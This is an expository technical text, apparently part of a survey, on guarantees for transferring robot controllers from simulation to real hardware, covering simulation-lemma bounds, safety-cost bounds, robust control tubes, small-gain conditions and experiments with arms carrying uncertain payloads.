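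The limit of 0.05 N·m was an assumption that could not be derived from any range of friction, gain or payload. Published analyses make stronger or weaker versions of this assumption. Fickinger and colleagues assume that the real robot is a member of the simulator family, which sets the residual to zero. *SPiDR* (2025) assumes only that the real transition distribution is within a fixed Kullback-Leibler distance of the average over the randomized simulators, whose range engineers choose from their knowledge of the robot. It then proves that a quantity computed from simulated data bounds the real Wasserstein error with high probability. Some ordinary behaviour still violates this weaker assumption. For example, if the real joint sometimes sticks and no simulator in the range ever does, the Kullback-Leibler distance is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

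Another approach is to widen the family beyond one set of equations. *PolySim* (2025) trains across several simulators, whose dynamics can differ in more than parameter values, and bounds the gap to the real robot by a Wasserstein distance. By the triangle inequality, the mixture's Wasserstein error is no larger than the weighted average of its members' errors. That average still includes any error all the simulators share, such as omitting the same backlash or treating contact in the same wrong way. The paper's theorem makes a stronger claim, that the mixture has a smaller gap than any single simulator in it, but this can't hold in every case. If one simulator were exact, mixing in others could only move the result away from the real robot.

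## Proofs of how much a shift in dynamics can cost a policy

Engineers can use the *simulation lemma* to turn a limit on the error in any one simulated step into a limit on how far such errors can lower a policy's return over a whole run.

Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), as a step in analysing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. They compare two Markov decision processes with the same N states, in which every transition probability and every expected reward differs by at most α. The discounted return of any policy then differs by at most ε, provided that α is no larger than a constant times

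(ε / (N T G))²

where T is a number of steps long enough that later rewards hardly matter and G is the largest return possible in T steps.

The proof separates out the paths that include a transition whose probability is below some small β. These paths are too rare to contribute much in either process. On the other paths, an error of α changes each transition probability by a factor between 1 − α/β and 1 + α/β, and the product of T such factors stays close to 1 if α/β is small enough. Setting β = √α keeps the error from both groups of paths small, which is why the condition on α contains a square.

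The dependence on N makes this version useless for a robot. Dividing one joint's angle and speed into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the error in return to at most 10 would then require α below 10⁻¹⁴. This did not matter for Kearns and Singh's purpose, because they only needed the requirement to grow polynomially with the number of states.

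### The version without the number of states

Later work limits the error in the whole transition distribution instead of in each probability, and N drops out. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between P_sim(· | s, a) and P_real(· | s, a) at any state and action. Suppose also that the simulated and real robots earn rewards by the same rule, between 0 and 1 per step. Then for every policy

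| J_sim − J_real | ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

To prove this, let V_sim(s) and V_real(s) be the policy's expected returns from state s in the simulator and on the robot, and let e be the largest difference between them at any state. The immediate rewards are equal and cancel. The remaining difference is γ times the gap between the average of V_sim over simulated next states and the average of V_real over real ones. We can change one ingredient at a time. Replacing V_sim with V_real changes the average by at most e. Replacing the simulated distribution with the real one changes it by at most δ/(1 − γ), because V_real lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

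e ≤ γe + γδ / (1 − γ)

and solving for e gives the bound.

With δ = 0.0717, the value for the earlier joint with noise of 0.5 rad/s, and γ = 0.99, the bound is 710. No policy can have a return above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible result.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace the excess to the recursion, which adds another error of δ at every step, as if the total misplaced probability could grow without limit. With δ = 0.0717, that total would pass 100% at the fourteenth step.

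### Tracking the overlap

Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap* of the two state distributions, which is the probability they have in common:

overlap = Σ min( p(x), q(x) ) = 1 − TV(p, q)

Both robots start in the same state, so the overlap is 1 at first. At each step, the two transition distributions from any state overlap by at least 1 − δ, so at least that fraction of the shared probability at that state stays shared. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ.

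The shared part earns the same reward in both systems. At worst, the rest earns 1 per step in one system and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences gives

| J_sim − J_real | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.0717 this is 100 − 12.35, or about 88.

Lobel and Parr write their formulas with the L1 error ε_T, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 2δ. Substituting a total variation distance of 0.0717 for ε_T gives 355 for the old bound and 78 for the new one, but 78 is too small to be valid.

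A two-state example shows that nobody can improve the new bound without using more information. The robot is either upright, which earns a reward of 1 per step, or fallen, which earns 0. The simulated robot never falls. The real one falls with probability 0.0717 at each step and never gets up. Starting from upright, the return is 100 in simulation and 12.35 in reality, and the difference equals the bound exactly.

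### Long horizons

The example also suggests a simple reading of the formula. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the expected return as a 1% chance that the run ends at each step. The model error adds a further 7% chance, so the guarantee covers about 12 steps' worth of reward instead of 100. As a share of the largest possible return, the tight bound is

γδ / (1 − γ + γδ)

It is small only if δ is much smaller than 1 − γ.

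| Total variation δ | Old bound, γ = 0.99 | Tight bound, γ = 0.9 | Tight bound, γ = 0.99 | Tight bound, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.0717 | 710% | 39% | 88% | 99% |

To keep the bound to 10% at γ = 0.99, δ must be about 0.0011. For the joint with a more realistic noise of 0.05 rad/s, the simulated speed would have to be accurate to within 0.00014 rad/s per step. The limits on friction, gain and payload allowed an error 640 times as large.

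Most robots won't behave like the two-state example. Under constant torque, the fastest joint within those limits has a total variation distance of 0.22 from the nominal one after ten steps (again with noise of 0.5 rad/s), while the overlap argument gives a bound of 0.52. The bound is tight for the worst pair of systems with a given δ but can be far too large for other pairs. A smaller bound requires information besides δ, such as how far the real robot's next state lies from the simulated one, or how often the policy reaches the states where the simulator is wrong.

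### A bound on the real cost of unsafe behaviour

*SPiDR* uses both. Besides its reward, each step has a cost, say for hitting an obstacle. C(π) is the policy's expected discounted cost, and the robot counts as safe if its real cost stays within a budget. For a single simulator, the paper's lemma reads

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γL / (1 − γ) × average of W( P_sim, P_real )

The average covers the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation and gives later ones less weight. L is the Lipschitz constant of V_real, which now means the expected future cost on the real robot from each state. With many randomized simulators, the bound also averages the right side over the simulators.

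The proof imagines a run that follows the simulator for the first k steps and the real dynamics from then on. With k = 0 the run is entirely real, and as k grows it becomes entirely simulated. Raising k by one changes a single transition. The robot reaches that transition by simulated motion and continues from it by real motion, so the change in cost is γᵏ⁺¹ times

(average of V_real under P_sim) − (average of V_real under P_real)

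Adding these changes over all k gives the exact difference between C_sim and C_real. Jamieson states the simulation lemma as this equation in a 2026 lecture on statistical reinforcement learning. The last step turns the equation into an inequality, because the two averages of V_real differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

An example from *SPiDR* shows how a small error in the simulated dynamics can make a policy unsafe. A robot starts in state 0 and moves permanently to either state 1, where each step brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or state 2, where it gets neither. The first of its two actions leads to state 1 with probability 0.51 in the simulator and 0.52 in reality, and the second with probability 0.50 in the simulator and 0.51 in reality. The Wasserstein error is 0.01 for both. With γ = 0.99 and a cost budget of 50.49, training selects the first action because it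 earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation, but its real cost is 51.48, which exceeds the budget.

The lemma's bound on this excess is 0.99, which equals the true value. Future cost differs by 100 between states 1 and 2, which are one unit apart, so L is 100. The simulator is wrong only at state 0, which the robot visits once, so the average error is 0.0001. Using the largest error instead of the average would give a bound of 99.

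### When a fall or collision breaks the assumption

A finite L means that the real robot's expected future cost changes gradually with its state. *SPiDR* assumes this for every policy, on the real robot and in every simulator.

A collision can violate the assumption directly. If the cost is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise, the immediate cost jumps at the surface of the obstacle, and so does the future cost, however noisy the motion is. A cost that rises gradually as the clearance shrinks can remove this jump.

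A fall is harder to handle because the jump in future cost comes from the dynamics. Suppose a legged robot recovers from any lean below 5 degrees, falls from any lean above it, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step after a fall. An arbitrarily small increase in lean at 5 degrees can then raise the future cost from 0 to nearly 100, so L is infinite and the lemma gives no bound.

Random disturbances smooth this jump, as they do for an impact. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that a little Gaussian noise can make a value function differentiable. With noise of 0.001 rad in the lean, the slope can still reach about 40,000 per radian. An average error of 0.0009 rad would then allow an excess cost of about 3,600, although the largest possible cost is 100.

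The value function can fail to be Lipschitz without any fall or collision. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) points out that this can happen even when the dynamics, reward and policy are all Lipschitz, because small differences between states can grow from step to step. According to *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023), the value function is Lipschitz if the system's largest Lyapunov exponent is below −ln γ. This exponent is the long-run exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. At γ = 0.99, the condition allows the separation to grow by about 1% per step. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes positive exponents as typical of many continuous-control environments. A positive exponent still satisfies the condition if it is below −ln γ.

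Above that rate, the value function is in the worst case only *Hölder continuous*, meaning that the difference in value between two states is at most a constant times a power of the distance between them. If separations grow by 5% per step, the power is about 0.21, and making the simulator ten times more accurate lowers the bound by only 38%. This weaker result still requires the dynamics to be Lipschitz, which they are not during a hard impact.

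Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, replace the unknown L with constants for the dynamics, reward and policy. For systems without randomness and with a known reward, they prove

| J_sim − J_real | ≤ γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

where ε is the largest error in the next state and L_r, L_π and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, policy and dynamics. They checked the formula on 525 small artificial systems. It held in all of them, and at the median it was about 65 times the true difference.

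The formula requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, which rules out most robot controllers. In the undamped one-joint example, L_f is at least 1, so L_π has to be below about 0.01. The earlier controller commanded 20 N·m per radian, and no choice of units makes it satisfy the condition. The condition is this strict because a Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the policy reacts but not in which direction, so it is the same whether feedback pulls the joint back to its target or pushes it away.

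### Whose visits the average covers

The hybrid run could also begin with real motion and switch to the simulator. The proof works the same way, but it then averages the error over states that the *real* robot visits and weighs it with the *simulator's* value function. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove a total variation bound of this kind. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

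| J_sim − J_real | ≤ γ / (1 − γ)² × average of TV( P_sim, P_real ) over real visits

If the error were δ everywhere, the averaged bound would be the same as the old simulation lemma. It is smaller when large errors are rare. Suppose the total variation distance is 1 close to a joint's hard stop and 0.0001 everywhere else. The worst-case δ is then 1, and even the tight bound is 99 out of 100. If only one in 10,000 of the real robot's visits is close to the stop, the averaged bound is 2 out of 100.

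In the example of the robot that falls, the bound depends on which robot's visits it averages over. The real robot spends only 12.35 discounted steps upright, the only state where the simulator is wrong. Averaging over its visits gives a bound of 88, which equals the exact difference. The simulated robot is always upright, so averaging over its visits gives a bound of 710. The exact equation gives 88 with either robot's visits, but with simulated visits it requires the real value function. An analyst who doesn't know that function has to assume that its range is the full 100, although it is only 12.35.

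Each version of the bound needs something that is hard to get. The version that uses states visited in simulation, which are easy to collect, also needs the policy's value function on the real robot. The other version uses the simulator's value function, which the engineer can compute, but it needs states visited by the real robot. Recording those requires running the policy on the robot, which may be exactly what the bound was meant to make safe. Both versions also need the one-step error at the visited states, including the residual mismatch.

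Dann and colleagues use recorded data to avoid running every policy. They assume a constant κ such that no policy of interest visits any state and action more than κ times as often as the data do. They can then use κ times the average error over the data in place of the average over real visits. This assumption concerns which states the data cover, whereas the earlier coverage assumption concerned parameters. They count a policy's visits as a discounted total, so κ is at least 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. With the same γ, κ is at least 10,000 if a policy spends a tenth of its time in a kind of contact that makes up a thousandth of the data. If the data contain no such contact, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

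The proof of their Wasserstein version has a gap. The statement assumes that the *expected* value of the next state changes gradually with the current state, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that the value function itself is Lipschitz. With noise, the first assumption can easily hold when the second doesn't, so a jump in cost at an obstacle is still a problem for the proof.

### Choosing a policy in the wrong simulator

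All of these bounds compare one policy's return in two systems. Training raises a further question, because the policy that does best in simulation may not be the one that does best on the robot. Call the first π̂ and the second π*. Lobel and Parr write the loss from using π̂ as a sum of three parts:

J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) =

[ J_real(π*) − J_sim(π*) ] + [ J_sim(π*) − J_sim(π̂) ] + [ J_sim(π̂) − J_real(π̂) ]

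The middle part is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the simulator. Each of the other two is the error in evaluating a single policy, so the loss is at most twice the largest evaluation error. At δ = 0.0717 this bound is 175, which is more than the largest possible loss of 100. Guaranteeing a loss below 10 would require a δ of about 0.0005.

The last part tends to be positive because training favours policies that perform better in simulation than on the real robot. So a simulator with a small error on typical policies can have a large error on the one policy people intend to use.

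*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) applies the same argument with averages in place of the worst case. Its bound adds the total variation error over the simulated visits of π̂ to the error over the simulated visits of π*. An engineer can collect the visits of π̂ but not those of π*, which is unknown. Rigter and colleagues therefore replace both terms with the error over the visits of the policy for which this error is largest. The resulting bound no longer depends on the task, but it is more pessimistic.

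### Building simulators around the policies that will use them

Dann and colleagues take Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that further progress has to come from how engineers build simulators, because the analysis has little slack left. The usual method fits a model to recorded transitions by minimizing its average prediction error. They propose to look for the simulator that minimizes

max over policies π of | J_real(π) − J_sim(π) |

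This objective ignores errors that don't affect any policy's return. In the paper's example, a television in the background shows random static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but evaluates every policy correctly.

Searching over all policies is impractical, so they bound the objective through a second decision problem with the real robot's dynamics, where the reward at each state and action is the simulator's Wasserstein error there. The best policy in this problem accumulates as much error as possible, and ordinary reinforcement learning can be used to search for it. They prove that the largest performance gap is at most γL times that policy's return, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the simulator's value functions. The algorithm repeatedly finds such a policy, collects data with it and refits the simulator.

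The paper describes the two problems as dual and the error-seeking policy as the optimal adversary, but the theorem proves only an upper bound. A policy that stares at a television, for example, would accumulate a large error but have no performance gap. The method may therefore collect data on errors that do not matter for the task. It would also, by design, drive a physical robot towards the states where the simulator is least reliable, which are likely to include impacts and joint limits.

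The paper also argues against fitting by maximum likelihood, which controls the Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, because return depends on total variation (TV). Under the bound TV ≤ √(KL/2), guaranteeing a small total variation distance requires a much smaller KL distance. A guarantee of 0.0011 in total variation, for example, requires a KL distance of about 0.0000025. Dann and colleagues prove that when the target distribution changes between rounds, the average excess error in total variation can shrink as slowly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds under maximum likelihood, compared with T^(−1/2) for a method that minimizes total variation directly. They add that this disadvantage disappears when all the data come from one fixed distribution, so it may not matter much for a single robot whose dynamics stay constant.

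Their experiments used only simulated benchmarks, one of which stood in for the real world in each test. In five environments, the initial data under-represented difficult regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. The new method cut the prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with a model fitted only to the initial data. On the pendulum, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, which is the kind of trade-off the objective is meant to produce. Part of the improvement probably comes from the extra data that the new method, unlike the baseline, collected in the difficult regions.

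In a second experiment, policies were trained entirely inside the learned simulators. Those trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's failed on three. This is the fairer comparison because both methods had a million steps of interaction with the benchmark. However, the methods differed in both how they gathered data and how they fitted the model, so the result does not show how much each difference contributed.

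## Proofs for controllers built to tolerate the whole parameter range

The bounds on return compare averages over many possible runs, so they need transition distributions for both the simulator and the robot. In robust control, the engineer instead uses only the parameter limits to calculate the largest error that any allowed combination of values can cause, however unlikely that combination is. The engineer then designs a controller that keeps the robot within a known distance of its planned motion.

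### One joint under feedback

Take the same arm joint as before, with gain g between 0.9 and 1.1, friction c between 0.1 and 0.3 N·m, and inertia I between 0.10 and 0.20 kg·m². Under *computed-torque control*, the controller first chooses an acceleration a, then uses the nominal model to calculate the torque that should produce it. While the joint moves forward, that torque is

τ = 0.15 a + 0.2

The chosen acceleration is the planned one, a_d, plus a correction. Let e be the real angle minus the planned angle, and ė the error in speed. With gains of 400 and 40,

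a = a_d − 400 e − 40 ė

The real joint accelerates at a + η instead of a, where η is the mismatch between the real joint and the nominal model. The tracking error therefore obeys

ë = −400 e − 40 ė + η

At a torque of 2 N·m, the mismatch is at most 9 rad/s², as calculated earlier. It is larger during braking, because friction and the motor then act in the same direction. At −2 N·m, with the joint still moving forward, the nominal joint slows at 14.7 rad/s². The joint with the highest gain, highest friction and lightest payload slows at 25 rad/s², so the mismatch is 10.3 rad/s².

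A steady mismatch of 10.3 rad/s² pushes the joint off its path until the correction balances it, at e = 10.3/400 = 0.026 rad, or about 1.5 degrees. These gains make the loop *critically damped*, so it returns from a disturbance without overshooting. The error at any moment is then a weighted sum of past mismatches, with positive weights that add up to 1/400. So if the joint starts on its path, a mismatch that varies but never exceeds 10.3 rad/s² also keeps the error within 0.026 rad. The same calculation for the speed error, where some weights are negative, gives a bound of 0.38 rad/s.

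### Tubes and tightened limits

As long as the torque stays within 2 N·m, the real angle stays within 0.026 rad of the planned one. Control engineers call this band around the plan a *tube*. A planner can treat the joint as if it followed the plan exactly, provided that it first moves every limit inward by the tube's half-width, a step called *constraint tightening*. If an obstacle blocks the joint beyond 1 rad, the plan must stay below 0.974 rad, and a speed limit of 2 rad/s becomes 1.62 rad/s.

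The torque limit needs the same treatment, but the engineer can apply it only after choosing the feedback, because the correction uses torque too. A mismatch of 10.3 rad/s² can drive the correction as high as 13.1 rad/s², since the feedback reacts to speed as well as angle. Even if the joint is only meant to stay still, the controller may then command 0.15 × 13.1 + 0.2 = 2.17 N·m. A motor limited to 2 N·m can't deliver that, so the shortfall adds to the mismatch and the bound of 0.026 rad is no longer guaranteed. Using a stronger motor helps, but larger torques also allow larger mismatches, which offsets some of the gain. For a joint that only has to stay still, the check succeeds once the limit reaches about 3 N·m.

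Many robots combine tubes with *model predictive control*, which optimizes the next few moves, carries out the first and then plans again. The tube can start narrow at the robot's measured state and widen along the plan. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum:

δᵢ₊₁ = 0.815 δᵢ + δ₁

Here δᵢ is the size of the tube i steps ahead and δ₁ is the largest error that one step can add. Feedback removes 18.5% of the existing error at each step, so the tube levels off at 5.4 times δ₁, nearly reaching that size by the end of the 20-step plan. However, the paper's design condition, as printed, supports only a weaker rule, in which the square of the error is multiplied by 0.815 at each step and the error itself by √0.815 ≈ 0.90. The tube would then level off at 10.3 times δ₁, nearly twice the size that the planner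 allows for.

Noisy sensors require a second margin. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) bounds the distance between the planned and estimated states and between the estimated and true states, then tightens each limit in proportion to both bounds. For the joint, the second margin can be almost as large as the first. An angle accurate to 0.001 rad gave a speed estimate that could be off by 0.2 rad/s. With gains of 400 and 40, these errors can add 8.4 rad/s² of false correction, enough to push the joint another 0.021 rad off its path.

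### The small-gain condition

The figure of 10.3 rad/s² applies to a joint under full braking torque, but the calculation above also used it for a joint standing still. A better bound lets the mismatch depend on the commanded acceleration. For the joint,

η = Δ a + d

where Δ = 0.15 g/I − 1 is the relative error in the motor's effect and d = (0.2 g − c)/I comes from friction. Within the limits, Δ lies between −0.325 and 0.65, and d between −1.2 and 1.2 rad/s².

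This equation describes a loop in which a mismatch makes the feedback command a correction, and the joint carries out the correction inaccurately, which creates more mismatch. One unit of mismatch can produce at most 1.27 units of correction, and these produce at most 0.65 × 1.27 = 0.83 units of new mismatch. Because the mismatch shrinks with each trip round the loop, the total is at most 1/(1 − 0.83) ≈ 5.7 times the initial mismatch. The *small-gain condition* requires this product, 0.83 here, to be less than 1. When the condition holds, the joint is stable for every parameter value within the limits. A joint that doesn't meet it may still be stable, but this argument can't prove it.

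With the small-gain bound, the joint passes the torque check at 2 N·m for planned accelerations up to 0.56 rad/s². This limit is still very low, mostly because of the nominal model. The true ratio g/I is between 4.5 and 11, and the nominal values give 6.67. If the controller instead assumes the midpoint, 7.75, the largest relative error drops from 0.65 to 0.42.

| Controller's assumed g/I | Largest planned acceleration, constant bound | Largest planned acceleration, small-gain bound |
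|---|---|---|
| 6.67 (nominal) | none | 0.56 rad/s² |
| 7.75 (midpoint) | 3.8 rad/s² | 5.0 rad/s² |

The slowest joint within the limits can accelerate at 7.5 rad/s² under 2 N·m, so the bottom right entry leaves about a third of even that joint's acceleration unused. Changing one number in the controller helped more than changing the method of proof.

For a whole arm, Helwa, Heins and Schoellig (2018), in *Provably Robust Learning-Based Approach for High-Accuracy Tracking Control of Lagrangian Systems*, use a similar condition. The relative error in the inertia matrix must be below 1, or the extra torque that fights the mismatch could create more mismatch than it removes. They suggest that the controller assume an inertia halfway between its lowest and highest values, and state that the relative error is then at most

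(highest − lowest) / (highest + lowest)

For the joint, this formula gives 0.33, but the true value is 0.5, because an inertia of 0.10 responds 1.5 times as strongly as the assumed 0.15. The formula is correct if the controller instead uses the midpoint of 1/I, which corresponds to an inertia of 0.133. The difference matters more for wider ranges. For inertias from 0.1 to 0.4, an estimate halfway between the limits gives a relative error of 1.5, which violates the condition it was meant to guarantee.

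### Keeping separate errors separate

The small-gain condition is conservative because it uses only the size of Δ, so it must cover errors that change over time or arrive late in the most harmful pattern. If Δ is constant, as it is when the payload doesn't change, the joint under continuous feedback is stable for every Δ above −1. A joint with a tenth of its nominal inertia, for which Δ is 9, would settle, but the small-gain condition guarantees stability only when the size of Δ is below 0.79.

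With several joints, much of the lost precision comes from ignoring where errors can occur. Suppose that a unit of mismatch at an arm's shoulder makes the feedback command up to 1.2 units of acceleration at the shoulder and 6 at the wrist, because the shoulder swings everything beyond it. A unit of mismatch at the wrist leads to up to 1.2 units there but only 0.06 at the shoulder. If the values at the two joints are combined by taking the root of the sum of their squares, the largest amplification is 6.2. An analysis that treats the arm's errors as a single block can therefore allow relative errors of at most 1/6.2, or 16%.

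That analysis accounts for an error in which a command at the wrist causes a mismatch at the shoulder. An error of this kind with a size of one sixth would be large enough to sustain itself, because the shoulder's mismatch returns to the wrist six times larger. But if the uncertain quantities are the gains of the two motors, no such error exists, because a weak wrist motor weakens only the wrist.

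*Structured uncertainty* is a description that includes this information. When each error stays at its own joint, the engineer may measure the two joints in different units without changing the size of any relative error. Measuring wrist accelerations in a unit ten times as large changes the cross terms from 6 and 0.06 to 0.6 each. The largest amplification falls to 1.8 and the tolerable error rises to 56%. The same arm, with a 20% uncertainty in each motor's gain, therefore fails the first test but passes the second. Control engineers call the sharpest measure of this kind the *structured singular value*. Its reciprocal is the size of the smallest error with the given structure that can destabilize the system.

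A payload is different because its one unknown mass changes several entries of the inertia matrix at once, in fixed proportions. The analysis should keep the mass as a single unknown, because treating the entries as independent would again allow the impossible combinations described earlier.

### Arms that carry an uncertain payload

*Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) applies these ideas to arms whose links and loads have uncertain mass and inertia. Its system, ARMOUR, combines a robust controller with a planner that accounts for the controller's worst tracking error. *Serving Time* restates the central lemma and uses it on a physical arm.

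The controller watches a mixture of the speed and angle errors,

r = ė + K_r e

and an energy-like quantity V = ½ rᵀ M r, where M is the arm's inertia matrix. It adds enough torque to keep V below a limit V_M that the engineer chooses. If the smallest eigenvalue of M is at least σ_m for every posture and every allowed set of parameters, then r can't exceed √(2V_M/σ_m). The angle error obeys ė = −K_r e + r, so it can't exceed that value divided by K_r. The speed error is the difference between r and K_r e, each of which is at most √(2V_M/σ_m). At every joint, therefore,

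| e | ≤ (1/K_r) √(2V_M/σ_m)

| ė | ≤ 2 √(2V_M/σ_m)

For the single joint, where σ_m is 0.10, choosing K_r = 20 and V_M = 0.0134 gives an angle bound of 0.026 rad, the same as before. The speed bound is 1.03 rad/s instead of 0.38, because it adds the two largest values, which rarely occur together.

These formulas barely depend on the payload limits, but a less certain payload takes more torque to control to the same accuracy. ARMOUR therefore calculates in advance all the torques a candidate trajectory might require, and rejects the trajectory if any exceeds a motor's limit. It also widens the planned path by the angle bound, works out the space the whole arm could sweep through, and checks that space for obstacles. On their project page, Michaux, Holmes and colleagues show simulated tasks such as moving a heavy dumbbell of uncertain mass around obstacles.

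In *Interval-Arithmetic-Based Robust Control of Fully-Actuated Mechanical Systems*, Giusti, Liu and Althoff describe how to calculate the robust torque while the robot moves. They use interval arithmetic to find the worst mismatch for the arm's current state, so the designer doesn't have to estimate one bound for all states beforehand. For the joint, the controller would use the mismatch at the present torque instead of 10.3 rad/s² throughout.

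The lemma assumes that the true masses, centres of mass and inertias lie within their intervals, that every joint has a motor, that encoders measure the angles and speeds, and that the arm starts exactly on its path. Each later plan has to start from the previous planned state, not the measured one, so that the error bound carries over. The equation of motion in *Serving Time* contains neither friction nor motor gain, and the lemma as stated there does not cover errors in either.

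The value of σ_m is also less certain than the rest of the proof. *Serving Time* finds it by sampling, which can miss the smallest value, and reports 8.04. That is far more inertia than the last link of a small arm could have on its own, so the model presumably includes the motors' rotors, whose inertia the gears multiply. If the model left out the rotors, the same V_M would give a much larger error bound.

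### Carrying an object that can slide or tip

*Serving Time* extends ARMOUR to a waiter's task, in which a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm carries a loose object on a tray. The object stays in place if it keeps pressing on the tray, if friction can supply the sideways force, and if the combined force passes through its base. The planner requires all three conditions to hold for every allowed mass and inertia and at every moment, including between time steps.

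In 100 simulated tasks with random obstacles, the new planner reached the goal 91 times, stopped safely 9 times and never let the object move. ARMOUR, which has no contact constraints, reached the goal 64 times and broke the contact limits 6 times. With a cruder guide to the goal that ignored obstacles, the new planner succeeded only 44 times but still never broke the limits, because the arm stops whenever the planner can't find a safe way to continue.

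The physical arm carried a plastic cup of metal nuts weighing 592 g, and the planner allowed for a 5% error in the load's mass and inertia. Before the last of three runs, the experimenters removed 28 g of nuts, or 4.7%, without updating the planner, and the cup stayed in place. This change was nearly as large as the allowance, but it was tested in only one direction and one run. Removing 28 g also hardly changes the load on an arm of this size, and the tracking error's distance from its bound cannot be determined from the cup staying in place.

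Heins and Schoellig (2025), in *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transportation with Uncertain Inertial Parameters*, criticize the small uncertainty and slow motion in that work. Their robot carried tall boxes, and their planner allowed the centre of mass to be at any height and anywhere at least 1.5 cm from the sides.

Eight constraints are enough to cover every allowed position of the object's centre of mass. For a given motion, the force and torque that the tray must supply are linear in the object's mass, centre of mass and inertia. The forces and torques that the contact can supply form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two in the set is also in the set. So if the tray can hold the object with its centre of mass at each of the eight corners of the allowed region, it can also hold the object with its centre of mass anywhere in between. The mass drops out because a heavier object needs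 more force from the tray but also presses harder on it.

Their planner ignores uncertainty in the inertia matrix, so they check the finished plan separately. For each instant, an optimization finds an upper bound on how far any physically possible mass distribution inside the box could violate the contact limits. For the robust plans, the bound was negative at every box height, meaning no violation, but the margin halved as the height increased from 30 to 60 cm. Plans that assumed a single centre of mass failed the check at every height. The check covers only the planned motion, at 10 ms intervals, and not the robot's actual motion.

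In simulation, the robust plans delivered the box in all 135 combinations of target, centre of mass and inertia at each height, and the box never shifted by more than 2 mm. The physical robot was an arm on a wheeled base, and a bottle of sugar in one corner of the box created the hidden imbalance. Every method worked with a 28 cm box, but only the robust plans succeeded in all their runs with a 56 cm box. Using the plan that assumed a central centre of mass, the robot dropped the larger box at once on the way to one target and on the second run to the other. A plan that assumed a centre of mass at the top of the box, a natural guess at the worst case, did no better because the box was also heavier on one side.

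Robustness made the motion slower. For the tall box, the highest planned speed fell from 2.36 to 1.08 m/s and the highest acceleration from 4.46 to 0.87 m/s². Geometry explains most of this. On a level tray, a 56 cm box tips at about 2.6 m/s² if its centre of mass is in the middle, but at about 0.26 m/s² if it is at the worst allowed corner. The robust plan can exceed that figure because the robot tilts the tray as it accelerates. This trial is stronger evidence than the trial with the cup of nuts, since the uncertainty was large and the alternatives failed. It does not test for errors in the robot's own dynamics, which Heins and Schoellig assume to be negligible.

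### Keeping a distance when the effect of a torque is uncertain

A tube needs a planned path to surround. The robust safe set algorithm of Noren and colleagues works without one, by correcting another controller's commands when the robot comes too close to an obstacle. It tracks the quantity

φ = d_min² − d² − k₁ ḋ

where d is the distance to the obstacle, ḋ its rate of change and d_min the smallest distance allowed. φ is positive when the robot is too near or approaching too fast. Whenever φ is at least zero, the algorithm has to choose joint torques u that make it fall at a set rate. The rate of change of φ has the form

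φ̇ = drift + b · u

where the vector b shows how each joint's torque affects φ. Uncertain link masses produce a whole set of possible vectors b. If two of them point in opposite directions, a torque that moves the arm away from the obstacle under one brings it closer under the other.

Noren and colleagues prove that a suitable torque exists if the angle between any two possible b vectors stays below 90 degrees by a fixed margin and none of the vectors shrinks to zero. The algorithm then pushes along the b vector whose largest angle to any of the others is smallest. The single joint always meets these conditions because g/I is positive throughout its range. An arm can violate the angle condition because the masses of its links affect the direction in which a torque accelerates the hand.

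They tested the algorithm on a simulated two-link arm that had to reach a series of goals while staying 0.15 m away from a cursor that a person had moved. The mass of each link was uncertain by about 3.6% either way. The robust version had no violations in three trials, but an ordinary safe controller that used running estimates of the masses also had none. Violations occurred only when they froze the estimates at random values. These trials don't show that the robust step was necessary, perhaps because the masses were already well known.

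In each of the three trials, the arm reached at least as many goals with the robust step (3, 7 and 4) as with the ordinary controller (1, 7 and 4). Adding a further penalty for uncertain parameters reduced the counts to 1, 4 and 1. The proof also assumes unlimited torque, but the simulation capped commands at 20 N·m, so the arm may be unable to brake in time. The single joint's tube failed its torque check for the same reason.

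### The cost of an oversized bound

An engineer who is unsure of a bound can choose a larger one, and the proofs remain valid. Helwa and colleagues measured how a larger bound affects tracking. Their controller adds to the usual feedback a term of size ρ that pushes against the tracking error, where ρ is an upper bound on the mismatch. In one version, ρ was fixed at 1000 rad/s². In another, a statistical model estimated ρ from the last 20 measurements. The tests used a simulated two-link arm that followed 12 trajectories, with the controller's link masses wrong by 10, 20 or 30%.

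| Error in link masses | No robust term | Fixed bound | Learned bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.155 rad | 0.048 rad | 0.008 rad |
| 20% | 0.279 rad | 0.050 rad | 0.010 rad |
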